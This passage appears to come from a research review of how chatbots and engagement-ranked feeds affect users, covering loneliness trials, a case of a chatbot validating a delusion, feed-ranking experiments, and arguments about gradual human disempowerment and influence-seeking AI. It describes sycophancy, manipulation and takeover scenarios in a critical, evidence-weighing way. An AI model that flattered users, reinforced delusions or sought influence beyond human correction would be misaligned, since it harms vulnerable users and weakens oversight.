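People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to have worse outcomes, but the voice versions that people used for longer were associated with slightly better outcomes, at least at ordinary levels of use. The comparison between versions is the relevant one for training that uses time spent as a reward signal, so the loneliness of heavy users does not by itself show that training for more use would make people lonely. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it also does not show why participants overall became slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable over the month. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible reasons.

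A chatbot can probably also do some good if its makers design it to. In Cachia, Zhao and colleagues' *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), for six weeks 486 American students either had Flourish, a well-being app, or were on a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks how they feel and suggests something to do, often with other people, such as complimenting someone. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings (0.33 standard deviations) and a stronger sense of belonging, and their loneliness fell more. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change.

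Expectation may explain part of these gains, because students on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. Most of the positive results were barely statistically significant, and such results often shrink when somebody repeats the study. Two of the researchers work for the company behind the app, and another advises it and owns shares. Even so, the trial illustrates how a chatbot's effects outside a conversation depend on what it encourages people to do there.

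### Delusions and suicidal crises

The average user in these trials was little better or worse off, but the most serious reports concern people who were far from average. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), the psychiatrists Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed that the chatbot validated and encouraged the idea, and told her "You're not crazy." She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but three months later she became psychotic again and was briefly readmitted.

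The logs are better evidence than a patient's recollection because they record what the chatbot wrote and when, but they cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. The woman was also taking prescription stimulants and had slept little, and both can contribute to psychosis. Before the relapse, she had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulants while continuing to use chatbots heavily. The chatbot may have started the delusion, shaped one that was already forming, or prolonged it. A case report can establish that this kind of reinforcement happens, but not how often.

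In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people who might be at risk.

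People have psychotic episodes and suicidal crises without chatbots, and some of them will mention it to whatever they happen to be using, so these figures are not counts of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Finding out whether a chatbot adds to the danger requires the relative risk, which is the rate among users divided by the rate among comparable people who do not use it. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for psychosis or mania would give a relative risk of 2 if 0.035% of comparable non-users were in the same state in a given week, but 0.5 if 0.14% were, in which case chatbots might even be protecting people.

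In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, about 6–8% of people in each group got markedly worse on short screening questions for depression or anxiety between the first session and the follow-up, or crossed the threshold that suggests a clinical problem. The rate was about the same for people who had asked a chatbot for advice and people who had chatted about hobbies. Without the hobbies group for comparison, readers could have wrongly concluded that asking for advice caused the deterioration.

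The counts are also uncertain because such crises are rare, as OpenAI acknowledged. Suppose that 0.05% of users are in crisis, and that an automated classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everybody else. It would flag 0.095% of users, and more than half of those would be false alarms. A classifier that missed most cases would instead produce too low a count.

Randomised trials would settle whether chatbots cause psychotic episodes if they could be large enough. If a chatbot doubled a person's chance of an episode over a few weeks, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 in each group. Even if none of 1,000 chatbot users in a trial became psychotic, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be 2.4 million people out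 of 800 million.

Safety precautions, as well as size, limit what these trials can show. Cheng and colleagues steered people towards fairly minor conflicts, Luettgau and colleagues filtered the replies, and Kirk and colleagues monitored participants throughout. Most trials asked participants to talk for five to 20 minutes at a time. The woman in the case report had been using a chatbot immersively while short of sleep, and no ethics board would let researchers assign people to do that.

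## What experiments on recommender systems show

Companies have ranked feeds by predicted engagement for more than a decade, and researchers have tested the effects on people's own accounts, sometimes with tens of thousands of participants. Changing one person's feed for a few weeks usually shifts that person's views or mood only slightly. But most of these experiments cannot measure the effects an algorithm has through the accounts people have already chosen to follow, or through the friends and publishers who write the posts.

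Researchers have used three designs:

| Design | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change the ranking of some users' feeds | The effect of one ranking compared with another | Lasting effects of the old ranking, and effects that reach both groups |
| Pay some users to leave | The effect of the whole platform, compared with whatever people do instead | Which feature is responsible, and effects on people who refuse the money |
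| Simulate the users or the ranking | Feedback loops over long periods, and changes that apply to everybody | How strongly real people react, which the researchers have to assume |

Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender could run for hundreds of steps only because its programmers had decided in advance how users would react.

### Turning the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a reverse-chronological one, which puts the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more untrustworthy content, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Over three months, the new feed had no significant effect on their political knowledge,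 on how polarised their positions were, or on affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party and its supporters.

A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), kept the algorithm but showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third less content from sources that shared their politics. It found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

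These results are good evidence that replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed for three months does little to an individual's politics. They are weaker evidence that the algorithm is harmless, because a chronological feed also has faults. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* drew the lesson that such feeds may not improve social media. A feed with less abuse and more untrustworthy news could also push attitudes in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

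Meta also changed the algorithm during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. For part of the experiment, then, the comparison group had a version of the algorithm designed to show less of this news than usual.

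Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If that drop had applied throughout the experiment, the gap under the ordinary algorithm would have been about 22% (59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 78). This is a rough upper limit on the correction, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. The criticism mainly concerns what people saw. The experiment cannot show whether the ordinary algorithm would have changed their attitudes.

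### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues varied only people's exposure to hostile political posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published under another title in 2025. Switching to a chronological feed, by contrast, changes many things at once. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed. It used a language model to score each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others. X had no part in the experiment, and about three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their feed.

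The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the reranking took place in the last seven. 1,256 people completed it. The day after it ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale of 0 to 100, than a control group did. People who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than a separate control group. Piccardi and colleagues say each shift is as large as roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as these estimates. Nobody checked whether the shifts lasted beyond that day.

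Mood changed too, but briefly. In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100, and people shown more rated it about 5 points higher. In the final survey, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they said social media had made them feel such emotions over the past week.

The reranking had no significant effect on visits, likes, reposts or time spent. An earlier test on a fixed feed, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), had also reduced partisan animosity without a significant change in time spent. If hostile posts don't affect engagement, a company that tunes its feed for engagement gains nothing by adding or removing them, and its usual measurements would not reveal the harm. But the reranking may have affected reposts. People who got extra hostile posts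 reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and the experiment was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

Hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, though political posts in general got more than other posts. Ranking by engagement may therefore promote hostility mainly by promoting political posts.

### Turning the algorithm on

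By the time researchers turn an algorithm off, most participants have been using it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off. In 2023 X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and 24% of the participants were already using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one feed or the other for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between people who had to switch feeds and people who stayed on the same one.

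| Outcome | Switched to the algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative share of accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 (indistinguishable from zero) |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's political views to the right, but switching it off had no comparable effect. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations,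 which supplied 11% of its posts, compared with 27% in the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow help explain why the effect is one-sided:

algorithm → accounts followed → later chronological feed → views

A person who follows an activist because the algorithm recommended one will keep seeing that activist's posts after the algorithm is turned off. When the researchers checked everyone's chronological feed at the end, people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in theirs than people who had never left the chronological feed. A test that only turns the algorithm off does not remove this influence, and a test that lasts a few days may end before people have followed anyone new. The same mechanism could explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, though nobody has run an experiment there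 that turns the algorithm on.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers infer persistence by comparing two groups of people who had chosen different feeds before the study began. The chronological users were older and more educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but a trait that nobody measured, such as a stronger wish for control, could still contribute to it. The new follows may also be too few to explain everything. The algorithm raised the share of people following any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points and the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president by 7.4. (The first figure leaves out people who already followed one such account and added more.)

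### What people react to and what they say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people want to see what they react to, in a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

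Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political choices less, by 0.18. Those political tweets expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and reading them left people feeling worse about the other party. Twitter's own trials had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. At least for political tweets, then, the feed people spent more time on was not the one they preferred on reflection.

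Milli and colleagues also simulated ranking each person's 20 or so tweets by what that person had asked for. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want can remove posts they would rather not see, but people who enjoy attacks on their opponents will ask for those too, and nobody asks the opponents. Putting the less hostile tweet first when two were equally wanted reduced the attacks without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side.

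The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform with thousands of tweets to choose from might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. People answered right after reading each tweet, so their stated preferences, though more reflective than clicks, were no better informed about consequences.

### Mood, and paying people to leave

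In the most famous experiment on feeds and mood, Facebook hid some of the positive or negative posts from the feeds of users who did not know they were being studied. The experiment ran for one week in 2012 and included 689,003 people, and Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones in their own posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The effects were small, at most about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers called this emotional contagion, but they measured only the words people posted. Someone may hold back a cheerful post without feeling any worse, because it would look out of place among gloomy ones.

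Paying people to leave a platform tests the combined effect of everything it does. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), people who were paid to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections reported higher well-being. They socialised more with family and friends, watched more television alone, knew less about the news and became less polarised. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

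The experiment also gives reason to doubt a signal that seems more considered than a click, the amount people would have to be paid to give up the service. According to the American Economic Association, participants needed an average of $180 to quit Facebook for a month, and after a month away, the value they put on it had fallen by $14–18. Part of the value people put on a product may therefore come from the habit of using it.

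A much larger experiment before the 2020 election covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid 27% of them to deactivate for six weeks and the rest for only the first of those weeks, so that everyone experienced quitting. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, they reported effects close to zero on polarisation, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate. Given the experiment's size, this result deserves more weight than the one from 2018. But the platforms may still have contributed to polarisation in the past, even if using them just before this election changed little, as Matthew Gentzkow says in *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

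In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that leaving Facebook slightly improved mood, measured by an index combining answers about happiness, depression and anxiety. The improvement was 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.041, which missed the team's preset threshold after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, they cite an average improvement of 0.27 from psychological interventions. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar trade-off between knowledge and mood.

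Phone records showed that people who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore mostly compares using these platforms with using other apps. Spending less time on the phone might have improved mood more, or less. The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample, which would exclude anyone unwilling to give up Facebook for six weeks for $150.

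### Effects that reach both groups

All of these experiments compare people who live in the same society and read posts by many of the same authors. Suppose that a person's hostility towards the other party is

Y = a + d·T + s·p,

where T is 1 if that person has the algorithmic feed and 0 if not, and p is the share of all users who have it. The direct effect is d, and s is the effect that reaches a person through everybody else's use. People in both groups of an experiment live with the same p, so the difference between them is d. Introducing the algorithm for everyone would change hostility by d + s. Recruiting more participants makes the estimate of d more precise but does nothing to measure s.

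Such effects can spread through friends, and researchers have measured this. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an earlier experiment in which Facebook showed messages encouraging people to vote in the 2010 US congressional elections. The messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote. The researchers also compared recipients' friends with the friends of people who received no message, and estimated that another 280,000 people voted because a friend had received one. Counting only the recipients would have missed more than four fifths of the additional votes.

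That method requires a record of who is connected to whom, and some friends whom the change has not reached. The comparison is seldom possible for publishers and politicians, because they write for everyone at once. For example, if authors learn from engagement ranking that angry posts spread further, the share of angry posts they write might rise from 10% to 20%. The algorithm might then favor those posts, so that they make up 25% of what its users see. An experiment would compare that 25% with the 20% in the chronological feed and attribute 5 percentage points to the algorithm, when the full effect is 15. Milli and colleagues note that their chronological baseline has this problem, and that the algorithm has also influenced whom people follow.

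Effects through other people can also work in the opposite direction. Someone who quits Facebook on their own may lose touch with friends who are still there, whereas a whole group that quit together might meet more often. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing the platform for many users at once could change how people get information and what news outlets cover, and their experiment could not detect either change.

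Comparing whole communities would come closer to measuring d + s. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, which found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health. Many students at a college got Facebook at about the same time, so the comparison includes effects that passed between them. But Facebook had no news feed then, so ranking cannot explain the finding. Effects on national politics would be even harder to measure this way, because there are few comparable countries and no company is likely to assign them algorithms at random.

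### What carries over to chatbots

The gap between engagement and considered preference probably carries over to chatbots, since the trials of sycophantic and warm chatbots found something similar. The finding about follow lists may carry over too, because a chatbot with memory stores what a person has told it, and its users form habits about whom to consult. If a company removed flattery from a chatbot and found no change in its users after a month, the flattery could have had no effect, or stored memories, such as an account of a "toxic" sibling, could still be shaping the answers. To tell these apart, an experiment would also have to introduce flattery to people who have not had it, as Gauthier and colleagues introduced X's algorithm to people who had not been using it.

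The size of these effects does not carry over to chatbots. A recommender chooses among posts that other people wrote, mostly for a general audience, while a chatbot writes a reply to one person's question. The anger in a feed comes largely from strangers, and a small average effect from weeks of scrolling is a poor guide to the effect a long conversation about a family quarrel can have. The effect through publishers is also weaker for chatbots, because nobody has to write angrier posts to appear in a private conversation.

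Effects between users remain, though, and their combined effect can differ from the sum of the separate effects. In the sibling case, suppose both siblings ask a chatbot about the quarrel, and the chance of a lasting break is 2% if neither gets a flattering answer, 4% if one does, and 20% if both do, because a relationship can survive one stubborn sibling more easily than two. A company that tried a flattering version on a random 1% of its users would almost never give it to both siblings, so it would measure an increase of about two percentage points. After a full release, the increase for such pairs would be 18 percentage points.

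## Whether many small effects could add up to a catastrophe

Some researchers fear a harm much larger than a family quarrel or a swayed election. They argue that AI systems trained on short-term measures could gradually leave humanity unable to steer its own future, even if no system ever attacks anyone or breaks down. In outline, the argument is:

1. A handful of AI systems talk to, or make decisions for, a very large share of the population.
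2. Their errors push in the same direction.
3. The effects build up faster than they fade.
4. The errors also affect the people and institutions that would otherwise notice and correct them.
5. Society can therefore lose control of its course without any single event that a rating, a safety test or a newspaper would pick up.

### Two versions of the argument

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure over a short period from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals, because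 it searches through huge numbers of strategies for the ones that raise the measured result.

Christiano describes a gradual failure that he calls "going out with a whimper". Institutions already rely on stand-ins for what people want, such as profits or the number of reported crimes, and he thinks stronger optimisation will make these stand-ins diverge from the real goals. For example, a police force could reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding its own failures. He expects people to spot such problems and improve the measures for a while, but eventually the fixes will become too complicated for human reasoning and will themselves depend on trial and error. Countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really will be getting richer, so informed observers will disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when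 everybody recognises the failure.

The second half of the essay describes a sudden catastrophe in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until society could no longer recover if they all failed together. This could happen without small effects adding up, but a society that could no longer check its own systems would be more vulnerable to it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put more weight on whether people are still needed. In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit summarises the core argument as being that economies, states and cultures serve people mostly because people are so useful to them. That reason weakens once AI does the work. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less need of healthy, educated citizens and less to fear from a strike, as is already true of some oil states.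 Voters could still regulate companies, and public opinion could still restrain governments. But wealth also shapes politics and culture, so a loss of human influence in one area can spread to the others. Kulveit and colleagues fear a permanent loss of human influence, which could happen without any AI system seeking power.

Experiments on persuasion and mood therefore test only part of the argument. They provide evidence about whether AI distorts people's judgment, but almost none about what governments would do if they no longer needed workers.

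### Many injuries or one collective failure

Many separate injuries do not add up to a collective failure unless they interact or damage something that people share. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so something that happens to one user in 100,000 would happen to 12,000 people. If it were a lasting break with a sibling, it would cause a great deal of unhappiness, but courts, elections and newspapers would keep working as before. The same would probably be true if it happened to one user in 1,000, or 1.2 million people.

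Hiring shows how small effects can interact. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant has a one in ten billion chance of being rejected by all ten. If they all use the same system and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, the chance is one in ten, even though the total number of wrongful rejections is the same.

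### Whether the errors point the same way

Independent errors mostly cancel out in a large population. If a chatbot shifts each person's opinion by a random amount with a typical size of σ, and any two people's shifts have a correlation of ρ, then the average opinion of N people typically moves by

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If a million people each shift by a typical 1 point and their shifts are uncorrelated, the average moves by about 0.001 points. If the correlation between their shifts is only 0.01, the average moves by about 0.1 points, a hundred times as far. Adding more people hardly reduces that 0.1, so in a large population a weak shared bias can move the average more than strong but unrelated biases do.

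There is some evidence that different companies' models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper gives overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons.

But these figures are less alarming than they sound. The study measures an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If every question were a coin toss, and two forecasters independently misjudged the probability by typically 20 percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. Jo (2026) makes the general point in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much"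 depends on what independence should look like, and on which models and questions are included.

Sycophancy pushes people towards whatever they already think. If two siblings each ask a sycophantic chatbot about their quarrel, it tells each that the other is at fault, and the average opinion about who is to blame stays the same. But both may become less willing to apologise, which is a change in the same direction for everyone. Flattering the left and the right equally could likewise leave average opinion unchanged while making compromise harder. Any common effect chatbots have on society is more likely to be on habits, such as how confident people are in their views and whom they consult, than on particular opinions.

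A shared bias in advice matters only if it changes what people do. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) lists conditions that affect whether many people's decisions become correlated, including how few companies supply the models, how similar the answers are, how much the models personalise them, and how often people act on them. People do seem to act on personal advice often, since most people in Luettgau and colleagues' trial said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Personalisation could make decisions less correlated by giving people in different circumstances different answers.

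### When effects pile up and when they level off

Let x be how far a population's average opinion has moved, a the amount that each month's conversations add, and d the share of the existing shift that fades in a month. Then

x(t+1) = (1 − d) · x(t) + a.

The total stops growing at x = a/d, where the monthly loss, d · x, equals the monthly addition, a. In the table, a is 0.1 points a month on a 100-point scale.

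| Share that fades each month | Level at which the total settles | Time to get 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 points | 3 months |
| 10% | 1 point | 22 months |
| 1% | 10 points | 19 years |
| None | Does not settle (12 points after ten years) | – |

Political persuasion by chatbot looks most like the first row at first, because around 60% of the effect disappeared within a month in the British trials. But about 14% was left after ten months. If that remainder never faded, the total would keep rising by about 1.7 points every ten years. Nobody has followed people for long enough to know whether it fades. In the covert persuasion experiment, the weekly surveys showed no clear build-up over eight weeks.

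The formula also assumes that the same amount is added each month, but the existing shift may cause further shift. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes one way this could happen: models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. If this loop adds a further share g of the existing shift each month, the total settles at a/(d − g), as long as g is smaller than d. With a fade of 10% a month, a g of 5% doubles the final level from 1 point to 2, and a g of 9% raises it to 10. If g is 10% or more, the total keeps growing. A small effect can become very large this way, but only if the reinforcement nearly matches or exceeds the fading.

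*The Lock-in Hypothesis* demonstrates the loop in simulations and reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models. These drops fit the hypothesis, but a new release can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for. Even when people do become more alike, they may not be converging on anything false.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, simulated people taking recommendations from truthful, non-coercive AI systems. When the AI could affect people's values, it changed their goals drastically, even though the AI's influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than their other influences. Whether this would happen outside a simulation depends on how strongly friends, work and experience pull people's values back.

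Some changes barely fade. People may forget a chatbot's argument within weeks, but a newspaper that closed because its readers left won't reopen when they forget why they left, and a profession that has stopped training beginners needs years to recover. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is mostly about such lasting changes, so the fact that opinions fade quickly is weak evidence against it.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

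Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, analyzed Claude conversations in the largest study of these questions in ordinary use. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the team mainly assessed the potential for each of these three problems.

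The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard with only four levels.

For each of the three kinds of harm, the researchers found that between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 48,000 and 18,000 cases daily. The researchers think these rates are probably too low, since many cases leave no sign in the transcript, though false alarms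 could also inflate counts this small.

For all three kinds of disempowerment, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. By the covariance condition, training directly on those clicks could make such conversations more common. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected those with the highest reward-model scores. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This is better than the increase the thumbs data would suggest, but it also means that selecting by reward did little to reduce such replies. The grader was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

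In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talk about doesn't fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. As models improve, fewer people also have ordinary failures to complain about, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback.

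The study looked at each conversation alone, so the rising rate does not show whether effects accumulated in people, for example by worsening their judgment from month to month. Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual cases might become a social problem. Before AI outcompetes people at important work, teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working alone. If the human members leave questions of value to the AI, a growing share of influential work could express values that nobody holds. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

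### Whether anyone would notice

A slow change can go undetected because the usual tests compare each version of a system with the one before. Suppose that each of ten successive releases makes users 0.01 standard deviations less willing to compromise, and that a company's trials can detect only changes of 0.02 or more. No release would fail, but together they would have reduced that willingness by 0.1 standard deviations. The company could detect this by comparing the tenth release with the first, if it could still find comparable people who had never used either.

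The people affected may not report the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that in most conversations where Claude users had adopted a distorted belief, they went on believing it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could change culture faster than a society can develop "cultural antibodies", its defences against harmful ideas. They propose tracking how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government, which user ratings do not measure.

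OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and people quickly spotted Grok's remarks about South Africa. Both changes were abrupt and easy to recognise, so they show that correction works for sudden errors but not whether it works for slow ones.

People could also fail to notice these effects for some time without permanently losing control. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and never again have a realistic way to restore it. Heavy dependence on AI does not meet this test while voters, courts or owners can still change how AI is used.

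### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. In the formula's terms, they include g but leave out whatever increases d. Jedlička points to reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat, and to a long history of organised opposition. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so a failure in one need not be a failure everywhere.

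The covert persuasion study gives this some support, since even a restrained chatbot made people slightly more suspicious of it. In ordinary life, people can also consult friends, newspapers and rival chatbots, whereas most of the trials gave them only one source.

But resistance is not always enough. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that unsuccessful revolts can strengthen the order they oppose. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not escape this one, and expects a more violent and unpredictable future. A writers' strike has force because studios need writers, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about what happens when that need disappears. The main dispute is whether resistance would still work then, and earlier strikes cannot settle it.

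### Who would still hold power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post that describes itself as rough notes, grants that people may stop earning wages but argues that humans will still own the companies and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners, and if they earn wages, governments can tax them. As long as people have the money, they also decide which films, news and companions sell. The post also argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who flourish.

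The post makes a similar case about governments. It is hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would all lose power against their will, particularly if truthful AI advisers were warning them. More likely, a small group would end up with nearly all the power, which would be terrible for everyone else but is a different catastrophe. The post estimates that everyone losing power while AI does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is one person's guess, but the distinction matters because a society can lose democratic control long before everyone loses power.

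Another of its objections is that a gradual problem leaves people time to respond, with a growing understanding of the problem and capable AI to help them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, however, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to voluntarily hand over more and more power even if developers learn to make AI do what its users want, and thinks humanity would be unlikely to survive the result for long.

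However, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as a patient can look after their health by relying on a good doctor. According to the critical post, refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could even be a serious mistake. Both points depend on the AI serving people's interests, and users' approval is poor evidence that it does.

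*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also gives the strongest version of the argument its author could construct, in which approval plays a large part. In this scenario, hundreds of companies compete to sell AI products, and most customers prefer one that flatters them and plays down any long-term danger. Truthful products remain on sale, but their users are a shrinking minority because they are less keen to deploy AI and start AI companies. Nobody has tested this scenario over years. Almost half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment preferred a less flattering chatbot. A market can serve both groups, so the scenario also requires that people who choose candour keep losing money or influence because of it.

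## Tracing one person's harm back to a system

Suppose a company learns that lasting family breaks are more common among people who use its chatbot than among comparable people who don't. Some of those users would have fallen out with their relatives anyway, so the higher rate does not show that the chatbot caused any particular break. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) argues that measuring a cause's effects and deciding whether it produced a particular outcome are different problems that need different tools.

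In 2014 more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it had caused theirs (specific causation). The court thought general causation worth considering only for the highest dose, and found that the two women chosen as test cases had not established specific causation.

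Large trials and population studies can answer the general question. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) describes epidemiology as the study of whether exposing a population to something changes how often a disease occurs. The specific question is whether the drug caused diabetes in one of the women. Nobody disputes that she took the drug and developed the disease, but the answer depends on what would have happened to her without the drug.

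### The but-for test and where it fails

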